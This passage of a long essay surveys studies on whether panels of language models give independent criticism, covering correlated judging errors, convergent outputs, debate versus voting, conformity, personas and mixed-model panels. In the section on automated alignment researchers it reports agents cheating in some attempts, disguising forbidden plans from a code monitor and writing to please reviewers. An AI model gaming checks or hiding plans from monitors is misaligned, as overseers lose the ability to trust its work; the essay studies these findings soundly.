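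This correction may remove too little, because it assumes that two models' errors fall independently across questions, when both are more likely to miss the hard ones. It may also remove too much. If all 38 models learned the same misconception from the same websites, the answers of the other 36 will make the error seem to come from the question itself. Comparing the models' wrong answers with those of people who took the same exams would be a better check. If people who know as much as the models choose different wrong answers, the questions alone do not explain the models' agreement.

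### The strongest models of 2026

Most of these figures come from models well behind the best current ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several recent models as judges. Each judge chose the better response in each of 400 pairs, and the researchers compared its choices with reference labels. They also tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

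| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three judges from three rival companies gave about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies as among Google's Gemini models, but the correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight model was only 0.07. The mixed panel was equivalent to the largest number of independent judges, but its majority vote was less accurate than that of the three strongest judges because the weaker judges made many more errors of their own.

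Adjusting for difficulty, measured by how often the open-weight judges failed, hardly changed the correlations. Hossain and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

Mistakes in the labels could account for much of the correlation between judges' errors. Suppose two judges err independently on 4% of pairs, and 4% of the labels are wrong. On the mislabelled pairs, both judges will usually be right, but the researchers will count them as wrong. Each judge will appear to err about 7.7% of the time, and their errors will appear to correlate at 0.46. The measured correlation for judges with 92% accuracy was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label mistakes by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and found little change. However, they used their ten-judge open-weight panel, whose many real errors would hide the effect. Nobody knows how many of the 400 labels are wrong. In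 the study of Fermi problems, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as doubtful, and removing them made little difference to the shared errors.

Error correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model in a panel fails the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models all failed the same 16 questions out of 480, far more than the pairwise correlations predict. The gap remained when the panel had only one model from each provider.

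Forecasting questions have more reliable answers, because events settle them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 such questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these come from earlier research, so they do not show how correlated people's errors would have been on the same questions. Surprising events also make good forecasters err together. If an event with a 20% chance happens, two forecasters who both correctly gave it 20% will have the same error.

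### Imitating 277 philosophers

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested whether models can reproduce the variety of opinion among professional philosophers. They collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers and their answers to 100 PhilPapers survey questions on topics such as free will, God and personal identity. They gave each profile to a model, including the person's university, doctorate and specialisms, and told the model to answer as that philosopher. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of Llama that they had fine-tuned.

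Each answer received a score from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", with "agnostic" in the middle. The variance in the philosophers' answers to a question averaged 0.062. The models' variance ranged from 0.026 for GPT-5.1 to 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which assigned every philosopher the same answer on ten of the questions.

The models also exaggerated how much specialists agree. In the full 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' answers, the gap averaged 69 points. In four models' answers, philosophers of biology were far more likely than others to accept the "biological view" of personal identity, roughly that a person is a living organism. The survey reports no significant link between the two, so the models may simply have matched "biology"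 to "biological".

Shi and Haupt fine-tuned Llama to prefer philosophers' real answers to the opposite answers. This brought the distribution of correlations between its answers to different questions closer to the human one. But its answers became less realistic in another respect, because their variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028 and Llama gave the same answer for every philosopher on 15 questions.

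Even a model that understood philosophers perfectly would have shown too little variety in this test, because Shi and Haupt set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable answer. Suppose 60% of the philosophers with a certain profile accept physicalism, the view that everything is physical. The model would answer "accept" for all of them. The same effect can turn a modest tendency among specialists into near unanimity. Sampling at a higher temperature might restore some of the variety, and Shi and Haupt suggest testing this.

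The human data are incomplete too, with about 81% of the possible answers missing. Shi and Haupt attribute this to philosophers skipping questions outside their expertise. If those who answer have stronger opinions than those who don't, the measured human variance is too high. For some comparisons, including the one about biology, the sample has fewer than five of the relevant specialists, so those findings depend mainly on the larger survey.

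The study tests imitation, which is a different skill from criticism. A model might reproduce all 277 sets of answers without producing any objection those philosophers would raise, or treat all Aristotelians as alike and still point out that an argument ignores character. The study also doesn't show which opinions the models tend to express when they have no profile to imitate.

### Many models, one metaphor

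Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, examined what models write without an assigned profile. They sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, at a fairly high temperature. They scored the similarity between responses using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The maximum score was 1. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's own responses had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most responses to a request for a metaphor about time described time as a river. Jiang and colleagues don't determine the cause, but suggest that developers may share sources of data or train on text written by other models.

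Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores make the models look more uniform than they are. Two responses to the same request will have a similar topic, length and tone even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs that Jiang and colleagues had sampled with a method meant to increase variety. Some convergence remains, but much of the original score comes from the responses answering the same request.

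It is also unclear whether the models are more repetitive than people, because there is no human comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect metaphors from people online, but did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the metaphors. They do not dispute that the models favour one idea. About 90% of the responses that Jiang and colleagues shared with them used the river, and only 3% used weaving, which the original paper describes as a second cluster.

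A model's habit of writing about rivers is little evidence of how well it judges an argument. It is more relevant to looking for objections, which is also an open-ended task. If ten models each raise the most familiar objection to an argument, the author gets only one objection from the ten reports.

Jiang and colleagues also compared models' ratings of responses with ratings from 25 people, and the two matched less closely where the people disagreed with each other. This is partly expected, because the average of sharply divided ratings represents few of the raters. It is still a concern for philosophy, where people disagree about most of what a panel would have to judge.

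### Agreement without an answer key

Suppose models from ten developers all give the answer that suffering matters equally no matter who undergoes it. Perhaps there are good reasons to think so and each model learned to recognise them. Or perhaps the models were all trained on the same books, and raters with similar moral views rewarded that answer. Whether the agreement supports the claim depends on whether the models would have agreed even if it had been false, as with Mayo's severe tests. Showing that training produced the answer would not settle this, because training also produced the models' correct answer that Paris is in France.

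Researchers could investigate this by changing the training. Peter and colleagues compare models from eight families before and after post-training to see which solutions to climate change the models mention more or less often afterwards. Researchers could make the same comparison with philosophical questions. If the models disagreed before post-training and agreed afterwards, post-training would have caused the agreement, perhaps by improving their reasoning. To test whether it had, a developer could post-train one set of models only on mathematics and logic, and another only on raters' preferences. If only the second set came to agree, the agreement would probably reflect the raters' opinions more than the strength of the arguments.

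Tests of consistency don't need an answer key either. The rule in the example about parents discounts intuitions that evolution explains. A researcher could give a model two arguments of the same form, one using this rule against special duties to children and the other using it against the badness of suffering. If the model accepts one and rejects the other but can't name a relevant difference, it has made a mistake, even if nobody knows which verdict is wrong. If models from ten developers all make exceptions for the same intuitions, they probably share a bias. But a clever model will usually name some difference, and philosophers would then have to decide whether it is relevant.

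Surveys of philosophers can at least show which agreements among models need explaining. The 2020 PhilPapers survey predates the widespread use of chatbots, so they did not influence its answers. If philosophers were evenly divided on a question in 2020 and models from every developer now give the same answer, either the models have found something that half the profession missed or their training has favoured one side. To find out which, someone would have to examine the reasons the models give, and another model with similar training might find those reasons convincing only because its training favoured the same side.

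## What happens when copies of one model criticise each other

Copies of one model may share many errors, but they could still correct the errors they don't share by arguing with each other. A panel of copies can easily satisfy most of Longino's norms, but it is doubtful whether it can satisfy uptake, which requires a copy to respond to a good objection because the objection is good. Most of the relevant experiments use small models and questions with known answers.

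### Longino's norms in a panel of copies

Copies of one model need only a shared file, or a program that passes messages between their conversations, to criticise each other. A copy can answer every objection it receives within seconds, while a human author may wait a year for a journal to print a reply.

The copies also have public standards, because they all learned the same ones. But Longino wants a community's members to be able to criticise its standards, and a copy has little reason to contest a standard it would apply itself. Suppose all ten reviewers think a good moral theory is simple and impartial. They will mark down any argument that makes exceptions, and probably none of them will ask why morality should be simple. A developer could write a different standard into the prompt, but the challenge would then come from the developer rather than the copies.

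Copies of one model have equal authority almost automatically, since none has more prestige or better training than the others. The way a program presents their messages can still introduce small inequalities. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) showed each copy its peers' answers with the most confident peer first. This probably gave no copy much authority, because between 78.5% and 95.6% of the initial confidence ratings were the maximum of 100. But equality has a drawback when critics are so alike. A copy with no reason to trust one peer more than another may simply go with the majority, even when a peer in the minority has a better argument.

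Uptake is the hardest norm to check, because whether a copy changes its answer doesn't show whether it considered the objection. It may change its answer because it understood the objection or only because other copies hold a different answer, and it may keep its answer because it considered the objection and found it weak. Researchers therefore have to test whether good objections change more answers than bad ones do.

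### The case for copies as critics

An objection is sound or unsound no matter who makes it, including a copy of the model being criticised. A mathematician should accept a good counterexample even if it comes from her identical twin. Shared training does, however, affect which objections the copies think of and which they find convincing.

Copies also read in different contexts. The context of the copy that wrote the draft includes pages of its own reasoning leading to the conclusion. A copy that receives only steps 3 and 4 of the argument about parents only has to consider whether step 4 follows from step 3.

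Another argument is that a fresh copy has no stake in the draft. Tsui's experiments give this some support, because models corrected a planted error more often in a user's message than in their own reply. To find the cause, Tsui recorded the internal activations of two small models at the end of the error, once with the error in the user's message and once in the model's reply, and averaged the difference. Subtracting this difference while a model processed its own error made it correct more errors, but a random change of the same size generally did not. The models were apparently reacting to the label marking who wrote the text.

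Using a fresh copy probably helps the best current models only a little. The gap between correcting errors in a user's message and correcting the model's own was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, but small or negative for models trained to reason at length before answering. One such model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, reached the right answer to school maths problems in 92% of cases when the error was in its own reply and 89% when it was in the user's message. A model like this corrects its own draft about as well as someone else's, so a fresh copy gains nothing from not having written the draft. The copy may still benefit from not having read the reasoning that led to the mistake.

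### Is it the debate or the vote?

Research on debate between models usually starts from two 2023 papers. Yilun Du and colleagues had several instances of a model debate their answers and reported better results on factual and mathematical questions. Jie Huang and colleagues argued that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning unaided. Together, these findings suggested that other instances might supply the criticism a model could not give itself. But using several instances also produces several attempts at each question, which can improve results even if the instances never communicate.

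Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of debate from the effect of voting. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven test sets, and the researchers took a majority vote either immediately or after several rounds of debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy was right 72.1% of the time on average, and an immediate vote was right 76.9% of the time. When every copy read all the others' answers, a vote was right 73.8% of the time after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five. With Llama 3.1 8B, an immediate vote was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the best form of debate.

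Qwen's average was lower after debate because of one test set, simple arithmetic, where an immediate vote was right 99% of the time and a vote after two rounds of debate 76%. Without that test set, the immediate vote was right 73.2% of the time and the vote after debate 73.4%. For Llama, the immediate vote is still about 2.5 points ahead when arithmetic is left out.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, in which a copy's opinion is modelled as an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The copy answers by drawing from the urn, and adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it sees from a peer. Suppose a copy has six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time, and it sees one answer from a peer with an identical urn. With probability 0.6 the peer is right and the copy's share of correct balls rises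 to 7/11. With probability 0.4 the peer is wrong and the share falls to 6/11. The expected share is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6, the same as before. The share is therefore a martingale, a quantity that can change from round to round but does not rise or fall on average.

Voting does help in this model. If five copies are each right 60% of the time on a question with two options, and answer independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. If they debate first and all end up with the same answer, voting adds nothing. The average copy is still right only 60% of the time, and so is the group.

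The theorem assumes that copies respond only to how many peers gave each answer, so it describes a group that conforms and never criticises. A copy that reads "losing the evidence for a claim does not show that the claim is false" and sees the point would change its answer even if only one peer had written it. Choi and colleagues extend the model to open-ended answers by counting similar ones together, but this still leaves out the quality of the reasons. As evidence that real copies fit the model, their average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, but that would also happen if good and bad objections were equally persuasive.

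In another experiment, the researchers used the answer key to stop any copy from changing an answer once it was right. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic rose from 50% to 68%. This shows that copies often reach the right answer during a debate and then abandon it, but the 68% figure overstates their ability. A copy guessing at random among four options each time would pick the right one at least once in four tries about 68% of the time.

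Choi and colleagues also tried two rules that need no answer key. Under one, a copy keeps its answer if the majority agrees with it. Under the other, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules improved on ordinary debate but scored slightly lower on average than the immediate vote. The copies did better when they paid more attention to the majority, which is a bad sign for uptake.

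### Ten copies, three rounds and two controls

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested whether copies respond to their peers' reasons or just to being asked again, which a comparison with voting does not show. Each group had ten copies of one of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the first round, each copy answered alone. In the second and third, copies in the debate condition read their nine peers' answers and reasoning, with a warning that these might be wrong. In one control, copies instead read reasoning about unrelated problems. In the other, called self-correction, each copy saw only its own previous answer and the request to revise it. Every group chose its final answer by vote.

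One set of questions contained school maths problems that used unusually large numbers. The other contained college-level questions on physics, mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Model and questions | One copy, one attempt | Debate | Irrelevant reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
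| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, college | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, college | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, college | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate never beat self-correction. Copies of Qwen even did better on maths after reading reasoning about unrelated problems than after reading their peers' work on the problem they were solving. The unrelated reasoning may have shown useful arithmetic habits, but relevant reasoning should have helped more if the copies were learning from criticism.

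Some of these differences are uncertain. Apart from Qwen's 1,017 maths problems, each row is based on 100 questions, which the researchers ran three times. They seem to have counted these as 300 separate questions in their significance tests, which makes the results look more certain than they are. They found no significant difference for Llama. In formal logic, the subject closest to philosophy, debate did worse than self-correction for Qwen, equally well for Ministral and slightly better for Llama, but this comparison used about sixteen questions.

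Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, mostly because every copy had to read what nine others wrote. On the college questions, one copy of Qwen that was allowed to write at length and told to check its work scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, while ten debating copies scored 60.7% using 17,401.

### Did the copies conform?

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the failure to conformity, and report that copies adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time. They define this rate as the chance that a copy abandons its own reasoning for the most common answer among its peers. But their figures suggest that the rate includes copies that already agreed with the majority. When the copies read about unrelated multiple-choice questions, they were still counted as adopting the most common answer about 24% or 25% of the time, as one would expect by coincidence with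 four options.

An adoption rate that counts every copy matching the majority can overstate how many copies changed their answers. Suppose eight of ten copies answer B and two answer C, and one of the two then switches to B. Nine of the ten now match the majority, so the adoption rate is 90%, but only one copy changed its answer. A better measure would include only the copies that initially disagreed with the majority, and compare how often they switched when it was right and when it was wrong. If they switched equally often in both cases, they would be conforming.

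The comparison with self-correction is stronger evidence. Reading each other's work made the copies agree more but did not make them more accurate. On the college questions, an average of 90.1% of Qwen's copies agreed after a debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction, but the debating groups were less accurate. For Llama on maths, agreement was 67.6% after debate and 46.5% after self-correction, and accuracy was about the same.

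Ministral failed differently on maths. Copies with the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses, and agreement fell. The researchers examined the 100 cases in which self-correction succeeded and debate failed. In 96 of them, at least one copy had been right in the first round, and in 56, most of the copies had been right. The groups would have solved those 56 if the copies had followed the majority, but the extra text seems to have confused them.

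Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how often at least one copy had the right answer at the end but the vote went against it. This gap was largest for Ministral on maths, at 32.3 percentage points: a correct answer was present for 53.0% of the problems but won the vote for only 20.7%. A large gap can occur without any debate, so it doesn't by itself show that debate discards correct answers. For Llama on the college questions, the gap was 24.3 points after debate and 41.7 after self-correction. Some of the correct answers in the gap are also lucky guesses, since at least one of ten copies guessing independently among four options would be right 94% of the time.

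Lucky guesses are rare on the maths problems, because the answers are whole numbers, and debate still removed correct answers there. The share of problems that at least one Ministral copy answered correctly fell from 57% to 53% over three rounds of debate, but rose to 67% with self-correction. Losing a correct answer would be more serious in philosophy than in a quiz, since the one copy that has it may be the only one that has identified a hidden assumption.

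Making the copies more varied at the start did little to help. At a higher temperature, Qwen's copies agreed less on the maths problems in the first round (49.5% instead of 58.4%), but after the debate the difference was one percentage point. Letting each copy read only two peers preserved more disagreement on the college questions, as one would expect from Zollman's models, but accuracy stayed at 60.7%.

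### Larger models and models that reason

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, which also reason at length before answering. Bertalanič and Fortuna leave open whether frontier models would behave the same way, though they expect the conformity to persist. They ran two smaller experiments relevant to this question.

The first study used a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen on 100 maths problems. After debate, an average of 96.5% of the copies agreed, and no group changed its answer between the second and third rounds. Debate scored 58.6% and self-correction scored 63.0%. Choi and colleagues tested a model of the same size on easier problems and found that debate and an immediate vote did about equally well.

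The second used Qwen3-8B in a mode that reasons at length, and debate may have helped. On the college questions, ten copies voting without discussion were right 86% of the time, compared with 87% after self-correction and 90% after debate. In the second round of debate, 3.3% of the copies' answers went from wrong to right and 0.6% from right to wrong. Conformity could explain most of this, because copies that follow a majority will usually improve if the majority is usually right. It less easily explains why the group's answer improved, because that requires a losing answer to become the winning one. The gain is weak evidence that these copies responded to reasons, since it amounts to four questions out of a hundred and debate lowered the maths score by one point.

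A model that can follow a long argument is more likely to recognise a good objection, so results from small models may well underestimate current models as critics. They are better evidence about the debate procedure. If a group ends its debate with a vote, a copy with a good but unpopular objection has to convince most of the others, however large the models are.

### Better essays, fewer ideas

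Many philosophical tasks have no answer to vote on, so a panel is more useful for them if it produces several different ideas. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model debate for two rounds on open-ended tasks, including scientific ideas and argumentative essays. One copy then chose the best response. They repeated this 15 times for each request and compared the results with 15 responses from single copies. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is 1 if all 15 texts have the same meaning and 15 if they have nothing in common.

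Debate improved the responses, as judged by another language model. The average score for scientific ideas rose from 66.5 to 74.0 with Qwen3-8B and from 75.3 to 82.5 with Gemma 3 12B. But variety, which was already low, fell on all four tasks with both models. Before debate, fifteen of Qwen's essays were only about as varied as one and a half completely different ones. The Vendi score, which estimates the number of completely different responses in a set, dropped for scientific ideas from 2.54 to 2.47 with Qwen and from 2.69 to 2.44 with Gemma. Most of the other drops were under 0.1, so debate mainly made an existing lack of variety slightly worse.

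Nguyen and colleagues found that separate groups that never met tended to settle on similar ideas. They argue that agreement within each debate necessarily makes separate debates more alike. This seems too strong, because one group could agree on one idea and the next group on another. Still, the similarity they measured is more worrying than agreement alone, because a philosopher who ran several debates to collect objections might get well-written versions of the same few.

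### Automated researchers with a test to pass

Copies of a recent frontier model have done much better in research where they could test their ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, assigned groups of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to fix a fault in a small language model, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on several benchmarks, and the agent used the score to plan its next attempt. This continued for up to 48 hours.

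For each of the ten faults the agents worked on, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues had collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

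The agents could criticise each other's work in a forum where they shared results and code. To see how much the forum contributed, the researchers ran the project on one fault without it. The agents closed 17.1% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 23.3% with the forum. This suggests that agents with only their own scores achieved almost three quarters of the improvement, but each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be due to chance. Agents mostly learned from the forum which methods had scored well, so any benefit from it came largely from tests.

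Copies did criticise each other at one stage, before any training. One Opus 4.8 monitor read the code and rejected methods that broke stated rules, for instance by using benchmark data. Another checked the code against the paper. This criticism is useful, but it applies standards that people wrote and does not question them. The agents under review also knew how to write for the reviewer. A later scan of their work, including their reasoning, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in eight of those an agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Another Opus 4.8 model confirmed the cases, so cheating that the model tends to overlook would not appear in the count.

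The agents converged on a few methods, much as the small models converged on answers. In 98% of their attempts to reduce the model's tendency to give in to users, they trained it on its own answers, rewritten or selected so as not to give in. But for other faults, the agents switched approaches when a different one scored better on the tests, so the scores could correct a belief that all five shared.

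A shared mistake about what the benchmarks measure would be harder to find, and some research has no adequate benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that making AI systems safe involves many tasks that are hard to supervise. On these tasks, research by AI agents may look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither the agents nor the people checking them notice. Everyone could then be wrongly confident that the work has succeeded. Most philosophical arguments are at least as hard to check as this research.

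Nobody can say exactly how much of the agents' success came from tests and how much from criticism. Chen and colleagues removed the forum, the literature survey and internet access in turn, but always kept the scores. To measure what criticism contributes, they could let one group of agents exchange objections without seeing any scores, and give a second group neither objections nor scores. They could then compare the two groups' final methods. The second group would be in nearly the same position as the ten copies reviewing the argument about parents.

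### What the ten reviewers can do

The slip in step 4 can be fixed without a debate between the copies. At least one of the ten should detect it, and the system can then check the explanation and fix the step.

Suppose one copy also notices that the argument uses its rule only against the intuition about children. If the ten copies debate and then vote on whether the rest of the argument is sound, the objection starts with one vote against nine. In the experiments with small models, copies moved towards agreement whether or not agreeing made them more accurate. A stronger model may do better, but there is no reason to hold a vote. The system can give the objection to new copies, without telling them how many reviewers raised it, and have each copy answer it or revise the argument.

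The system could measure uptake by splitting copies into three groups. The first would read the objection alone, the second would also learn that nine reviewers had approved the argument, and the third would read a bad objection of the same length. If 60% of the first group accept the objection but only 20% of the second do, the copies are conforming. If 55% of the third group accept the bad objection, most of the 60% were just being agreeable. Someone must decide beforehand which objection is good, which is easy for step 4 but may be controversial for the rule.

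A copy that accepts the objection has to give up either the rule or the intuition that suffering is bad, and either change would make its views consistent. If training left all the copies more confident in the intuition than in the rule, they will probably all give up the rule, and further discussion among them is unlikely to change that.

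## How to make AI critics differ

To get criticism that copies of one model would not give, a developer has to make the critics different. Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to do this: sample more randomly, prompt copies to take different perspectives, or use models with different training or architecture. A developer can also give the critics different evidence. Deeper changes leave the critics with less in common, but such changes cost more and can produce a worse critic.

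### Sampling

Random sampling changes only which of its likely answers a copy gives. Besides raising the temperature, a developer can limit which tokens the program may choose from. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling allows the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose four words could begin a copy's main objection, with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. A top-k of 2 allows the first two words, and a top-p of 0.95 allows the first three. Under either setting, no copy will begin its main objection with the fourth word.

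In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested whether mixing temperatures helps. They had 23 open-weight models answer each question 9, 15 or 21 times and took a majority vote. In some runs every answer used the same temperature, and in others the temperatures ranged from 0.5 to 1. The difference in average accuracy was less than half a percentage point and could easily have been due to chance. But we can't tell from a majority vote whether the mixture would have produced more unusual objections.

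### Personas

Persona prompting gives copies different instructions but leaves them with the same weights and knowledge. Ferreira and colleagues started with 50 unusual personas, including a Zen master who communicates in koans. For each model, they picked the three personas whose representations in the model differed most, assigned one to each of three copies, and had the copies debate for three rounds. These teams averaged 81.9% accuracy across four sets of questions, compared with 84.4% for teams without personas.

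Ferreira and colleagues tested whether too much variety was the problem by running eleven teams for each model, from the three most similar personas to the three most different. The most similar personas lowered accuracy the most, by 4.3 points on school maths and 7.3 points on common-sense questions, while more varied teams did slightly better on some tasks. Playing any role at all seems to have made these models less accurate. More surprisingly, teams with very different personas disagreed in their first answers no more often than teams with similar ones, so the personas may have changed the copies' writing style more than their conclusions.

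These results may underestimate how well personas work with current models. The loss was smaller for more accurate models, and on two sets of questions the largest one tested, Llama 4 Scout, did better with varied personas than with separate sampling. The personas also had little to do with the tasks. Playing a Zen master gives a model no particular reason to notice a mistake in arithmetic, but playing a defender of family obligations would give a copy a reason to look for weak points in the argument about parents.

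A persona may help when a model missed a flaw because it didn't apply something it knows. For example, a model might be able to explain Aristotle's view of family affection yet ignore that view when it reviews an argument about parents, and telling it to argue as an Aristotelian could make it apply the view. The persona will still be based on the model's idea of an Aristotelian, which may be a caricature, as it was when models imitated philosophers in Shi and Haupt's study. When the model lacks the relevant knowledge, Singer and Garzino Demo seem right that its internal critics inherit its gaps.

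### Devil's advocates and authentic dissenters

Organisations also ask people to act as devil's advocates, arguing for views they may not hold. In experiments published in 2001, the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with authentic dissenters. Groups that heard an authentic dissenter found more and better solutions to a problem than groups that heard a devil's advocate. This was true whether the group believed the advocate agreed with the majority, knew the advocate sincerely dissented, or did not know what the advocate thought. In related work, people who listened to a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for the position they already held.

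These experiments are mainly about how listeners react. If even a sincere advocate did less good once somebody had assigned her the role, the others probably felt free not to take her seriously because of the assignment. An AI system can avoid this problem, at least in part, by passing on an objection without mentioning that its author was playing a role. It is harder to make an assigned critic search thoroughly for objections. A person who truly believes that a conclusion is wrong may spend weeks looking for the mistake, while someone assigned to oppose it may stop at the first respectable objection, and a copy with a persona is more like the assigned critic.

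*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of answering questions, including a debate in which one copy had to oppose the other for up to three rounds. On seven sets of text questions, this debate had the lowest average score with all five models tested. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was right 38.2% of the time, compared with 51.0% for a single direct answer and 53.9% for an ordinary debate. With GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 60.1%, 66.2% and 68.7%.

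An assigned opponent will do harm when the first answer is right, because it has to argue for a wrong one. (The method also used two copies where ordinary debate used three, so the opposition may not explain the whole difference.) The harm should be smaller if the system only collects the opponent's objections and checks them, because a bad objection to a good argument then wastes time but does not replace the argument.

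### Different evidence

A copy that has read something the others haven't can have a different perspective without pretending. In the example about parents, the developer could give one copy a review article on the biology of pain, another the work of philosophers who defend special obligations, and a third only steps 1 to 4. The first copy would be more likely to notice that the system's rule also counts against its intuition about suffering. Ferreira and colleagues mention earlier research in which debate helped most clearly when the participants had different information.

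One method that Li and colleagues tested, which gives each copy a different way to approach a question, may work for a similar reason. For text questions, one copy reasoned step by step, another first stated a general principle, and a third wrote a program. This did worse than ordinary debate with all five text models. For questions about images, the method used three other approaches and had the highest average score with all five models. Li and colleagues suggest that different approaches can find more information in an image, whereas a short text question gives every copy the same few facts. If so, varied methods of reading may be more useful for a long philosophical book than for a five-step argument.

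All the copies still interpret what they read with the same weights. A copy that tends not to criticize the intuition about suffering may read the article on pain and dismiss it as irrelevant to ethics. If the system also searches for the documents itself, it will find what it already treats as relevant, so a critic built on another model could choose some of them instead.

### Panels of different models

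Different models have different weights, though they will still have learned from much of the same text. The models have to be separate. Many leading systems use a "mixture of experts", in which a program sends each token to a few of the model's many components, called experts. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that these experts are not a panel, because developers train them all together towards one objective, and they divide up the work instead of checking it.

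Li and colleagues found little benefit from mixing models. They compared mixed panels of three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with panels of three copies of one model. In ordinary debate on text questions, the mixed panel and the best same-model panel both scored 72.9%, while the worst same-model panel scored 63.6%. With the other two debate methods, the mixed panel did slightly worse than the best same-model panel. On image questions, it beat the best same-model panel with only one of the three methods.

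This result is more favourable to mixing than it looks, because the researchers knew which model was best only after testing them all. A developer with a new kind of problem does not know which model is best, and a mixed panel protects her from choosing the worst one. This protection is particularly valuable in philosophy, where there may be no way to tell which model was best even after trying them all.

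To find out how much discussion adds to a mixed panel, Ferreira and colleagues compared debates by 80 mixed teams with votes by the same models. In each debate, three models exchanged answers over three rounds, for a total of nine answers. In each vote, they gave nine answers separately. Debate was 1.04 percentage points less accurate on average and did better in only 83 of 320 comparisons. A second set of problems gave a similar result. Teams of four models, with one of them included twice, did about equally well with either method.

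Mixing did help the weaker teams. In 19 cases, a team debate beat the team's best single model by at least 10 points. But in these cases, voting by the same models raised scores more on average, by 16.4 points compared with 13.5 for debate. The teams could therefore benefit from their models' different mistakes by voting, without a debate.

Some studies may have made debate look worse than it is because they did not check for a technical fault. Debates produce long transcripts, and five of the models that Ferreira and colleagues tested sometimes ran out of room and returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. Before the researchers corrected this, same-model debate appeared to be 1.84 points worse than separate sampling. Afterwards the difference was 0.06 points.

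### Do copies listen more to an outsider?

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, had three copies of Llama 3.1 70B answer hard maths problems and read each other's work. After the first exchange, the copies changed only 12% of their answers, and 89% of those changes led to a wrong answer. When the researchers replaced one copy with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the remaining copies changed 42% of their answers, and only 35% of those changes led to a wrong answer. By the last round, accuracy was 71%, compared with 42% for the panel of three copies.

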